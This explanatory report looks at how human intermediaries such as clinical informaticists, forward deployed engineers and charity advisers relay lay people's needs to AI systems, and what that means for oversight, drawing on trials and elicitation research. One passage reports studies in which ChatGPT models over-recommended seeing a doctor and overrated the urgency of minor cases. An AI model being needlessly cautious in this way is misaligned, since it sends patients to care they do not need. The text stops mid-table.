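# Human intermediaries between lay people and AI systems, and their effect on oversight

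## Who stands between people and AI systems

Many people who depend on an AI system never instruct it themselves. They rely on an intermediary, a person who instructs, configures or interprets an AI system on behalf of someone else. The intermediary finds out what they want, turns it into instructions the system can use, and often explains the output. Some intermediaries have job titles that reflect this role, while others do it as part of other work, such as advising clients at a charity.

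In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital nurse notices that some patients cannot cope at home because nobody asked whether they could climb their own stairs. She wants a tool that reads the patient notes and flags people who may need help at home, early enough for her to arrange it. She doesn't write software, and the hospital probably wouldn't let her connect a chatbot to patient records even if she did. So she describes the problem to a clinical informaticist, a specialist (often a clinician) who designs and maintains the hospital's information systems. He asks her questions, decides what "may need help" will mean, writes instructions for a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and connects it to the records. Some weeks later, a short list of names starts appearing on her screen each morning.

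The nurse is the end user, the person whose need the system should serve or who works with its output. The informaticist is the intermediary. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. The model company built the language model and probably doesn't know about this ward. The patients have the most at stake, but they are involved only through their data.

Her need reaches the model along a request path, from a remark on the ward to the informaticist's notes to written instructions. The model's output then follows a return path to the person who acts on it. The informaticist is on both paths. He decides what the model looks for, whether the morning list gives reasons, how long the list is, and what he tells the ward a flag means.

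Much of what the informaticist writes ends up in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the deployer gives to a language model and that the end user usually can't see. The model receives the same instructions before every patient's notes. They might tell it to look for signs that a patient lives alone, to skip anyone who is moving to a nursing home, and to give one sentence of explanation per name. If the informaticist forgets to mention patients whose husbands are at home but too frail to help, the tool may miss that problem on every ward that uses it.

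A system's fidelity is how closely its behaviour matches what the end user wanted. A tool that flags everybody over eighty could run without error and still have low fidelity, because the nurse was also thinking of the man of fifty-five with a broken hip and a third-floor flat, though she may never have said so. Her lay intent (what a person without technical training wants from the system) includes things she has not put into words, which is a large part of why the informaticist's questions matter.

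Oversight is people's ability to notice when an AI system is going wrong and to correct or stop it. On this ward, that ability is split between the nurse, who sees which patients the list missed, and the informaticist, who can change the instructions. Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. If a patient the tool missed falls at home, somebody may owe that explanation, but it is not obvious whether it should be the nurse, the informaticist, the hospital or the model company.

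### What intermediaries do in a working week

The informaticist's job is older than language models. The American Board of Medical Specialties approved clinical informatics as a subspecialty for doctors in 2011, according to *A Model Curriculum for an Emergency Medicine Residency Rotation in Clinical Informatics*. *Achieving ACGME Clinical Informatics Fellowship Accreditation*, an account of one institution's training programme, describes machine learning as a later addition to the field. Nurses also do this work. The first task listed in My Next Move's *Health Informatics Specialists*, a US careers profile, is to translate information about nursing practice between nurses and the engineers or designers who build systems. These specialists also design, test and modify tools, evaluate existing ones, and teach staff to use them.

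A forward deployed engineer does similar work, but for the vendor. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) defines the role as a software engineer who sits with a customer and builds the vendor's product into the customer's systems. The data-analysis company Palantir made the model famous, and until 2016 it employed more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). Palantir expects them to spend about a quarter of their time on the customer's premises, and the healthcare AI company Commure estimates up to half. One former Palantir engineer told Orosz that he had worked on the final assembly line at Airbus, and *The hottest new AI job* (Lee, 2026) describes engineers working in Singapore's banks, hospitals, ports and factories.

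These engineers spend less of their week programming than their job title suggests. In *The Pulse*, Orosz estimates that they spend roughly 25% of their time coding, 50% on integration (connecting the product to the customer's existing systems) and 25% in meetings and looking after the customer. The estimate is his interpretation of a Google job advert, informed by earlier conversations with people in the role, and nobody has measured the actual split. Many start-ups also send these engineers with the sales team to win over customers who doubt that the product will work for them.

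A solution architect usually works less directly with the code than a forward deployed engineer does. The architect learns what systems the customer has, designs how the AI product will fit in with them, and advises the people who build it. When OpenAI set up its forward deployed team in 2025, it kept the two jobs separate and treated the architect's as closer to professional services.

The prompt engineer's role is harder to describe because it has no standard definition. The best evidence comes from job adverts, which show what employers want rather than what prompt engineers do each day. Vu and Oppenlaender (2025) analysed 72 of them in *Prompt Engineer*. Employers wanted people who could write and test prompts, program in Python, and connect a language model to existing software. Communication and teamwork together made up 43.8% of the soft skills in these adverts, compared with about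 39% in adverts for other data and AI jobs. Vu and Oppenlaender think this reflects the need to translate what colleagues and clients want into prompts that work, which is plausible, although the gap is small. Not every prompt engineer translates for lay people. In July 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute advertised for a senior prompt engineer, at a salary of £65,000 to £135,000, to draw out what advanced AI systems were capable of.

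Then there are front-line workers who operate a chatbot for the person in front of them. Citizens Advice, a British charity that helps people with debt, benefits and housing, has an assistant called Caddy, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model. In SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), an account from the membership body for Scotland's charities, the process has six steps:

1. A client talks to an adviser.
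2. The adviser puts a question to Caddy.
3. Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources, such as the government's own website.
4. A supervisor reviews the draft.
5. The approved answer goes back to the adviser.
6. The adviser talks to the client.

Advisers use the AI system Caddy to help answer clients, who never use it themselves. *Building better frontline services*, a UK government page, reports that more than 40 local offices use Caddy and that, in a randomised controlled trial, it halved advisers' response times and doubled their confidence in their answers. The page gives no figure for how often the answers were right.

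Something similar happens in American mental health care. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes a language-model assistant for peer-run behavioural health organisations, which help people with mental illness or addiction who often also face poverty or unstable housing. Staff at one such organisation use the assistant in their daily work with the people they help.

### Single requests and standing settings

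These jobs differ in whether the person handles single requests or writes standing settings that govern thousands of uses, and in who pays the person's salary. These differences distinguish the jobs better than their titles do.

| Role | What the person mostly handles | Usual employer |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line worker | Single requests, one client at a time | The charity, clinic or public body that serves the end user |
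| Clinical informaticist | Standing settings | The hospital or health system, as deployer |
| Prompt engineer | Standing settings, after many trial requests | The deployer, or a company that builds AI products |
| Solution architect | The design within which others write the settings | A vendor or consultancy |
| Forward deployed engineer | Standing settings and the software around them | The vendor, or a services company tied to it |

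If an adviser words a question to Caddy badly, it spoils one answer, and the client is still there to say that the answer doesn't fit. An engineer's badly worded system prompt keeps spoiling answers, possibly for people who don't know the prompt exists, but one correction fixes it for everyone once somebody finds the fault.

Most real arrangements combine both kinds of work in sequence. A Caddy adviser chooses the question, but the team that built Caddy has already chosen which sources it may use, and a supervisor can check the answer on its way back. Somebody can also change when that check happens. In 2025 SCVO reported that supervisors reviewed every draft, with plans to automate the check for answers that proved consistently correct. The later government page describes Caddy as sending responses for human checks "when needed", which sounds like a narrower rule, though the page doesn't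 define when that is.

The employer matters partly because a vendor's engineer has a vendor's interests, and partly because it affects how long the person stays. The nurse can still find her informaticist next month, but Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sends customers a group of five or six engineers for about 45 days at a time (Quartz, 2026). Amazon says it designs these projects so that customers can manage alone afterwards, and that its engineers leave behind documentation and trained staff. If a setting later turns out to be wrong, a hospital that bought such a project depends on that documentation and staff.

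### How the titles are changing

In 2023 the press presented prompt engineering as a new career that paid $200,000 and required no coding. Searches for such jobs on the recruitment site Indeed peaked that April, according to *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (Fore, 2025). An Indeed economist told Fore that prompt engineering was a useful skill but "not an entire title".

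Job adverts support her claim. Vu and Oppenlaender collected LinkedIn postings from 60 countries on 7 April 2025 and found 72 for prompt engineers among 20,662 for five data and AI roles, or about one in 290. They argue that the date should have favoured the title, because language models were already part of everyday work and people still wrote most prompts by hand; AI agents that write and refine prompts themselves came into wide use only late that year. However, the search matched exact job titles, so it missed adverts for the same work under other names, and the comparison left out "AI engineer", a title whose duties overlap with prompt engineering. Prompt engineering appeared as a skill 285 times in the adverts for the other four roles and 47 times in those for prompt engineers, which hints that the work went to people in other roles.

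Over the same period, the forward deployed engineer went from a role peculiar to Palantir to one that is commonly advertised. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) reports figures from the labour-market data firm Lightcast showing that postings for the role in January to August 2026 were more than 1,000% above the same months of 2025, while technology postings as a whole grew 13%. The median advertised salary was over $188,000, compared with roughly $145,000 for a traditional software engineer. Rijo cites Indeed data that also show a rise, of over 800% within nine months of 2025. However, growth rates like these are easiest to reach from a small base, and the Lightcast figures include neither the number of postings nor the number of engineers in the role.

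The large vendors have put money behind the role. Four of them announced new organisations within about two months of 2026:

- On 4 May, Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) set out a joint venture with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, for mid-sized companies that lack the staff to build AI systems themselves. It named no sum.
- On 11 May, OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion of initial investment. OpenAI holds the majority and control, and an agreed acquisition of the consulting firm Tomoro was to bring in about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.
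- On 30 June, Amazon announced a $1 billion forward deployed engineering organisation within AWS.
- At the start of July, Microsoft announced Microsoft Frontier Company, with $2.5 billion and 6,000 "industry and engineering experts" to place with customers.

In Anthropic's example, engineers sit down with clinicians and IT staff at a group of medical practices and build tools around the way they already work. In a typical OpenAI engagement, engineers first look for where AI could create the most value, then choose a few workflows with the customer's leaders and operating teams, and then build, test and deploy. Unlike the nurse, who went looking for a tool to solve a problem she already had, these engineers start with a tool and look for the problem that suits it best, a difference that bears on fidelity.

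Some of this growth is old work under a new name, and the job-posting figures do not separate new jobs from renamed ones. Directions on Microsoft (2026), citing unnamed sources, says Frontier Company looks like a makeover of Microsoft's consulting arm and its Cloud Solution Architect programme. It also finds it unclear whether the $2.5 billion is new money. AWS is filling part of its organisation by moving existing staff. In 2025 Orosz saw a real difference between forward deployed engineers and consultants, but in May 2026 wrote that the forward deployed engineer's role was about to become indistinguishable from a solution architect's.

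The job title "prompt engineer" has vanished, but its duties are easy to find in other jobs, and they matter more to the end user than the title. In October 2026 Oscilar, a company whose software helps financial institutions detect fraud, sought a forward deployed engineer. Jobmeerkat's *Forward Deployed Engineer at Oscilar* (2026) summarizes the job as configuring and evaluating AI agents, prompts and decision rules for the customer's risk staff, as well as the points at which a human steps in.

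## What is lost when lay people instruct AI directly, and when an intermediary can help

Putting an informaticist between a nurse and a language model costs money, takes weeks, and adds another chance for her request to be misunderstood. It is worth doing only if she would get a worse result on her own, so the baseline for any intermediary is how well lay people do when they use the model directly. The most detailed measurement of this comes from medicine, where direct use is already common. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year.

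### A trial with ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

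Participants took up to two scenarios each and acted as the patient. Three groups each had a language model to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. All participants then said which health service they needed and which medical conditions they had considered relevant. The second answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' lists. Each group gave 600 responses.

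Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full text of the scenarios with no participant involved, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions the model had mentioned. That gives three places to look for the same information.

| Where a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
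| Model's replies in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models alone averaged 94.9%. The control group did better than all three groups that had a model, with 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* gives the control group's rate as 47%.

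The gap was smaller for choosing a course of action. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and participants using a model did so in fewer than 44.2%. That was statistically indistinguishable from the control group, so the chatbots had no detectable effect on participants' choices. Choosing the right course of action probably matters more to a patient than naming the condition, because someone who goes to hospital with meningitis will get treatment whether or not they know what it's called.

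### Where the information went missing

The fall from 94.9% to between 66% and 73% happened on the request path. The models could recognise these illnesses from a full description, but here they relied on a lay person's description. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The University of Oxford (2026), where the study's lead author works, summarises the problem as users often not knowing what information to provide.

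Two conversations about the headache scenario show how much one omitted detail can matter. Both participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, which was the correct advice because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Only the participant who got the correct advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is one of the main signs that separate this kind of bleed from a migraine. Bean and colleagues rightly present this as the model responding inconsistently to similar messages, but the messages also differed in a detail that a doctor would have asked about.

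The models caused some of the request-path loss themselves, so even a perfect description would not have recovered everything. In two of the 30 conversations, a model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia", and expanded on it.

At least as much was lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have scored about 34%, so participants were barely better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. When asked to justify their choices, two participants seemed to be judging the model as they might a person; one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

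The table does not give a strict chain of conditional probabilities, in which 72% of the correct conditions the model could identify reached the conversation and 50% of those reached the final answer. The figures for the models alone come from separate runs, in which Bean and colleagues asked outright for the relevant conditions. Participants might have asked only whether to see a doctor, in which case part of the apparent loss arose because nobody asked the model to name conditions. Participants could also name a correct condition that the model had never mentioned, as the control group often did without a model. The correct final answers are therefore not simply a subset of the conversations in which the model named a correct condition.

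The figures do set a firm upper limit for the return path, though. The model mentioned a relevant condition in at least 65.7% of conversations, and fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers were correct. Even if every correct answer followed such a mention, at most about 53% of the participants who saw a relevant condition went on to list one. The true share is lower if some participants identified a condition on their own.

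This is a problem for any plan that relies on hiring a better prompt writer. Suppose an intermediary fixed every problem with the requests, so that the model mentioned a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but participants still used its replies as badly as before. If the 50% ratio roughly held, correct final answers would rise to about 48%, which is no better than the result for people who used a search engine.

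All of these findings come from written cases. In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue that such studies are not enough to judge health software for the public, and that researchers should recruit people in advance and have them record real symptoms at home. It is hard to guess whether results would be better or worse with real patients. A real patient can press on the sore place and answer questions that a written case doesn't cover, but she has to notice her symptoms first, and she may be frightened.

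### Newer models and other tasks

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now several generations old. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but leave open whether people who use them will do any better. Medical knowledge was not the main obstacle to naming conditions, since the older models already named them correctly in 94.9% of cases when tested without users. Newer models would have to improve users' results mostly by getting users to supply details they left out and by making the best answer easier to recognise.

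Tests of later models mostly do not involve lay users. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports on a comparison of ChatGPT models up to GPT-5, in which almost all of them recommended seeing a doctor more often than necessary. Marvin Kopka, one of the researchers, said that newer models did not automatically give better answers to the questions that matter to patients. In a 2026 study described in *CARE-Bench*, the consumer product ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overrated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could safely manage at home. The models in these tests were given written cases, so the errors were not caused by lay people leaving out information.

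*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the closest thing to a repeat of the British trial. It was sponsored by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's trial listing, it compared people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine. No results appear to be public yet.

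Outside medicine, people sometimes do much better with a model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points on average, enough to beat the model alone. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored 39% by itself, raised people's accuracy by 16 points.

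The most likely reason for the contrast with Bean and colleagues is the form of the task. A multiple-choice question already includes the necessary details and the possible answers, so users have less to leave out when they prompt the model and less to misjudge when they read its reply. Most requests to an intermediary are more like the headache than the physics question. The advantage over the model alone isn't uniform either. *ChatBench* (2025), which collected this data, includes cases in which people with a model did significantly worse than the model by itself.

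Riedl and Weidmann also analyzed a second dataset of 1,621 people who received the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't talk to it. These people did better than people working alone only on questions the AI got right, and they did worse on every question it got wrong. The nurse's morning list is advice of this kind. By instructing the model for her, the informaticist saves her effort, but he may also take away her chance to argue with the model.

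### What a third person can add

None of the people in the trial by Bean and colleagues could have someone else type for them, so the trial doesn't show whether an intermediary would have done better. The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, narrows down how one could. Under this theorem, processing a message cannot add information about something the processor knows only from that message. An intermediary who has only the user's words can therefore reword them, but can't know more about the user's need than those words contain.

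In symbols, let X be what the user needs, Y the user's words, and Z the message that the intermediary gives the model. If the intermediary learns about X only through Y, the three form a chain, X → Y → Z, and

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. Its unit is the bit, and settling which of two equally likely needs the user has takes one bit. The proof is short. We can split what Y and Z together reveal about X in two ways, depending on which we read first:

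I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The term I(X; Z | Y) is the information about X that the intermediary's message, Z, adds for someone who has already read the original words, Y. It is zero in this chain because the intermediary had no other source. The last term, I(X; Y | Z), is the information about X that Y would still add for someone who had read only Z, and it can't be negative. So I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y).

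The theorem limits how much information the message holds, but an intermediary can still help the model make better use of that information. If the model responds poorly to certain phrasings, or puts the dangerous possibility halfway down a list, someone familiar with these problems can word the request to avoid them. There is some evidence that this is a distinct skill. Riedl and Weidmann found that the ability to work with an AI overlaps only partly with the ability to solve the problems alone, and that people who are better at inferring what information the AI has get better results from it. But an intermediary working only from the user's words can't add what they leave out, such as the fact that a patient's headache was sudden.

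There are two ways to break the chain. One is to ask questions, because the answers are new information from the only person who has it. How intermediaries question people, and how well it works, is the subject of the next section. The other is to know something about the setting that the user didn't say. An informaticist who has worked on the nurse's ward may know that most of its patients live in old buildings without lifts. Write S for this knowledge. The intermediary now draws on Y and S together, and what they jointly reveal about the need is

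I(X; Y, S) = I(X; Y) + I(X; S | Y),

which exceeds I(X; Y) whenever the setting reveals something about the need that the words left open.

Knowledge of the subject probably also helps people judge a model's answers, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants couldn't pick out the right suggestion. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without one. The trial had no group of lay people and used different cases, so its results can't be compared directly with Bean and colleagues', but the gain was large for users who knew roughly what a good answer would look like.

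A trial in two hospitals in western China comes closest to testing a human helper directly. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe PreA, a chatbot they built to interview patients on their phones before they see a specialist and then write a report for the doctor. They randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with a medical assistant beside them, or not use it, and analysed data from 2,069 of them. The interview took about three and a half minutes, and PreA cut the average consultation from 4.41 minutes to 3.14. Doctors also rated its reports far more useful for coordinating care than the control group's, but this is a weak comparison because the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex.

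The medical assistant made no measurable difference. Consultations in that group averaged 3.17 minutes, and the ratings from patients and doctors were similar too. Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can operate without staff support. That seems fair for this chatbot, but the result doesn't show that human intermediaries add nothing. The assistant offered guidance and technical help with the app, while PreA asked the medical questions. The assistant's job didn't include adding information about the patient that the patient hadn't typed, and the inequality gives no reason to expect a gain from such a helper unless the patient can't manage the app.

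Before the trial began, Tao and colleagues refined PreA with people who knew the setting: 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses. Primary care doctors advised on which questions were most worth asking, which roughly halved the length of the interview in pilot tests. An intermediary can therefore help before anyone uses the system, by deciding what it will ask.

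### An example with two possible needs

An intermediary can add information but can also garble the message, so a given intermediary may not help. A small invented example illustrates the trade-off.

Suppose "patients who may need help at home" has only two possible meanings, both equally likely. The user might mean patients who need a carer to wash and dress them, or patients whose home is itself the obstacle, like the man with the broken hip and the third-floor flat. Across many such requests, the user's words point to the right need 70% of the time. Assume the model does exactly what the message it receives points to, so a user who writes to it directly gets the right tool 70% of the time.

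Now add an intermediary who simply passes the request on, and who garbles 10% of messages so that they point to the other need. The message comes out right if the words were right and the intermediary kept them intact, or if the words were wrong and the garbling happened to reverse the mistake:

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66.

The user lost four percentage points by getting help. The user's words carried about 0.12 of the one bit needed, and the relayed message about 0.08, as the inequality requires.

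If the intermediary asks questions first, and so understands the need correctly 90% of the time, the same 10% garbling gives

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82.

The message now carries about 0.32 bits, more than the user's original words did. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the intermediary was no longer working from those words alone.

Let q be how often the intermediary understands the need. The message is right with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q, which equals the user's own 70% when q is 75%. So an intermediary who garbles one message in ten has to raise understanding from 70% to 75% just to offset those errors.

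More generally, if the user's words are right with probability p and the intermediary garbles a share e of messages (less than half), the break-even level of understanding is (p − e) / (1 − 2e). For a user whose words are right 70% of the time, it rises quickly:

| Messages the intermediary garbles | Understanding needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 30% | 100% |

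In the last row, even a perfect interviewer only matches what the user could have done alone. An intermediary can improve on direct use only if they garble the user's meaning less often than the user's own words would mislead the AI. Users who express themselves clearly are therefore hard to help. If a user's words are right 90% of the time, a 10% garbling rate cancels any gain from the intermediary's questions.

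Garbling is random in the example, but real distortion probably isn't. An intermediary may drift towards whichever tool is easier to build, or distort the message on purpose, a separate problem discussed later. The example also leaves out the model's own mistakes.

A standing setting applies one interpretation of the need every time the tool is used, so the informaticist has much more reason than a Caddy adviser to spend an extra hour asking questions. He spends that hour only once, however many times the tool runs.

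## Finding out what the person wants

An intermediary who only rewords a request can't add information to it, so much of what a human helper contributes has to come from asking questions. Reference librarians have long done this, and the classic account is Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). Taylor taped interviews of an hour or more with specialist librarians, whose readers included engineers and chemists. They told him that readers seldom ask at first for what they want, and one advised being "eternally suspicious". One request for a directory address turned into a search on moulds, and someone who asked whether a certain place existed needed information about rat repellents.

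### Four levels of one request

Taylor explained these odd requests with four levels that a need passes through before it reaches the library's files. The right-hand column shows how each level applies to the nurse's request.

| Level | Taylor's description | The nurse's need |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral | A need the person hasn't expressed, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction | Unease about how some patients get on after they leave |
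| Conscious | An ill-defined area of indecision, which comes out as a rambling statement | "We keep sending people home who can't manage, and then they're back" |
| Formalized | A clear statement of the question | Which patients, two days before they leave, won't be safe at home without help or changes to the home? |
| Compromised | The question reworded for what the system can deliver | "Can the AI flag everyone over eighty who lives alone?" |

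Taylor took the levels from earlier work, some of it his own, rather than from the interviews, and described them as convenient points on a continuum. He also said that no quantitative data about the process existed, so his claim that people tend to start with the compromised question, unless they know the librarian well, rests on what librarians told him.

The same seems likely to hold for AI, and the compromise may be worse. A library reader can look at the catalogue, while the nurse has to guess what a language model can do. She might specify age and living alone because the hospital's old software could filter by them, even though the model could have read a physiotherapist's note about the stairs.

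A good librarian works backwards from the compromised question to the formalized one, and to the conscious need if possible, and only then forwards to a search. Taylor's librarians asked about five things along the way, which he called filters. An informaticist could put the same five to the nurse:

1. **Subject.** Does "help at home" mean washing and dressing, cooking, stairs, or all of them?
2. **Purpose.** What will she do when a name appears on the list?
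3. **The person asking.** Can she arrange home care herself, or does she have to persuade someone else?
4. **Fit with the system.** Where do the patient notes mention stairs, if they do at all?
5. **Acceptable answers.** Would she read thirty names each morning, or only five?

Taylor thought purpose was probably the most important, because people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it. Suppose the nurse says she needs the list because she has to book an occupational therapist two days ahead. The informaticist then knows when the list must arrive, and that it should include patients who have a problem with the building, such as the man with the broken hip. A filter for patients over eighty would miss him.

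After the first questions, the librarian might make a brief search and come back to ask whether the results were roughly right. The informaticist can do the same by running a draft on last month's patients and showing the nurse ten names. He will learn things from her objections that she wouldn't have thought to mention. One of Taylor's librarians complained that putting a question in writing doesn't help, because it gives no feedback. A hospital that accepts requests for AI tools only through an online form has the same problem.

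### How much the interviewer adds

Software engineers call this work requirements elicitation, a name that suggests the customer already has the requirements in mind and somebody only has to draw them out. Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath (2022) tested how far this is true in *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* They had a man play the administrator of a company that runs camps, and gave him about 50 short statements of what he wanted from a new system, such as being able to add and track campers. Thirty people acting as analysts each interviewed him twice, two weeks apart, and then wrote 50 to 60 statements of their own.

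Only 30% to 38% of the analysts' statements contained content already in the customer's. Most of the others refined his ideas, and between 12% and 20% were about new topics. Administrative tasks such as registering campers made up 64% of the customer's list but an average of 26% of the analysts' lists, while the share about communication rose from 15% to 32%. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that analysts and customers create requirements together.

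Some of what the analysts created was probably useful. More than half of them added something about security or privacy, which the administrator hadn't asked for but which a company holding children's records ought to have. He could also have come up with new ideas during the interviews. The 30% to 38% therefore compares the analysts' work with his first ideas, and a low figure doesn't have to mean that they misrepresented what he wanted.

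The differences between analysts are harder to explain away, because they all interviewed the same man. The share of statements about his main concern ranged from 6% to 55%. Two nurses with the same need could get very different tools, depending on who interviewed them.

### Engineers who interviewed experts

In the 1980s, AI projects employed knowledge engineers to interview specialists about how they reached decisions. The engineers turned the answers into hand-written rules for expert systems, which were programs that applied the rules to imitate a specialist's judgement. The interviews were more about what specialists knew than what they wanted, but like informaticists, knowledge engineers had to turn what a non-programmer knows into instructions for a machine.

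The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied knowledge engineers at work. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she reports that they thought acquiring knowledge from an expert was conceptually straightforward, and slow only because it took so many hours face to face. They hoped to automate it. Forsythe thought it was slow because it involved interpretation and translation, which are difficult however much time anyone has.

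*Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a paper Roy wrote for a course at MIT, sums up what Forsythe thought the engineers left out. They assumed that an expert's knowledge was all in the expert's head and that experts reason by formal rules, much as the programs did. They therefore missed tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do but can't easily put into words, and knowledge built into how a workplace is organised. They interviewed experts without watching them work, and often let one expert represent a whole field. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the engineers' methods, also found that they tended to put too much trust in textbooks and in experts' own accounts of how they solved problems.

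The finished systems tended to fail abruptly on cases just outside what their rules covered, which their builders called "falling off the knowledge cliff". The builders treated this as a purely technical fault. Forsythe blamed it partly on the builders' unexamined assumptions, though fieldwork can't show how much those assumptions contributed.

Roy's other explanation for the engineers' narrow idea of knowledge is that their software accepted only formal rules. Which explanation is right matters for AI today. A language model accepts ordinary prose, so if the software was to blame, much of the problem has gone. If the engineers' assumptions were to blame, an informaticist can write a system prompt in excellent English and still leave out whatever the nurse does without thinking. Both explanations are probably partly true, but prose doesn't help when nobody mentions something. The nurse may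 judge whether a patient will cope by watching him get out of a chair. She might never say so in an interview, and if nobody writes it in the notes either, the model can't use it. An informaticist who spent a morning on the ward could find out both that she does this and that it isn't in the notes.

### Whether trained intermediaries do better

In medical libraries, McKibbon and colleagues compared trained intermediaries with people searching for themselves in *How good are clinical MEDLINE searches?* (1990). They gave doctors and trainees at a teaching hospital three hours of instruction and practice in searching MEDLINE, a database of medical articles. They picked 104 of these novices' searches at random and gave each question to a librarian and a clinician with search experience, who searched independently. Expert clinicians rated the articles that all three had found.

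Librarians beat the novices on recall (the share of relevant articles that a search finds) and precision (the share of articles found that are relevant). They matched the experienced clinicians on recall and had better precision. In a later trial, McKibbon, Haynes and colleagues gave doctors a one-hour class and an hour of searching beside a librarian, but the doctors' first searches were still worse than librarians' on both measures (*A study to enhance clinical end-user MEDLINE search skills*).

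The most surprising result of the 1990 study was that only 20% of the relevant articles turned up in more than one of the three searches. Out of every 100 relevant articles, 80 turned up in only one search and 20 in two or three. That makes 120 to 140 finds in total, or 40 to 47 per searcher. The average searcher therefore missed more than half of what the three found together.

The searchers may have interpreted the same question differently, or they may have interpreted it the same way and chosen different search terms. We can't tell which from the overlap figure, but either way a doctor who relied on one searcher got one person's version of the question. The study also provides limited evidence about elicitation, because the researchers gave the librarians the questions to search. The librarians' advantage probably came more from skill with the database than from skill in interviewing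 doctors.

Experiments on requirements interviews directly test how well people ask, and their results are less favourable to experienced people. In *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and colleagues (2024) had students and professionals interview a customer about one subject they knew and one they didn't. On the unfamiliar subject, no kind of experience made a difference. On the familiar one, interviewing experience improved results a great deal, while years of professional experience made them moderately worse. They also review an earlier study of 54 professional analysts with an average of 11 years' experience, in which those with more years didn't elicit more requirements, or broader or deeper ones.

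A better-planned interview may help more than a more experienced interviewer. *Knowledge Acquisition Using Structured Interviewing* (Agarwal and Tanniru, 1990) compared free-form interviews with interviews structured around a model of the business decision. According to Aranda and colleagues, novices who used structured interviews got better results than experienced interviewers who didn't. The experiment had only 30 participants.

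These findings suggest that a forward deployed engineer who has interviewed a hundred customers may do no better than a beginner in a first conversation about a hospital ward. The hospital's own informaticist is more likely to benefit from practice, because he knows the setting. But the experiments tested single sessions, and an engineer who stays for 45 days has time to learn. Being an outsider can also help. Ferrari and colleagues cite research in which knowing a subject led analysts to discard relevant information, and other research in which groups generated ideas more effectively with a member who knew nothing about the subject.

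Medical interpreting shows what can happen when the intermediary has no training. In 2012 Flores and colleagues studied recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professional interpreters took part in 20 visits and untrained ones in 27, and the other 10 had no interpreter. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review of such studies, gives these figures:

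| Share of all errors | Professional interpreter | Untrained interpreter | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
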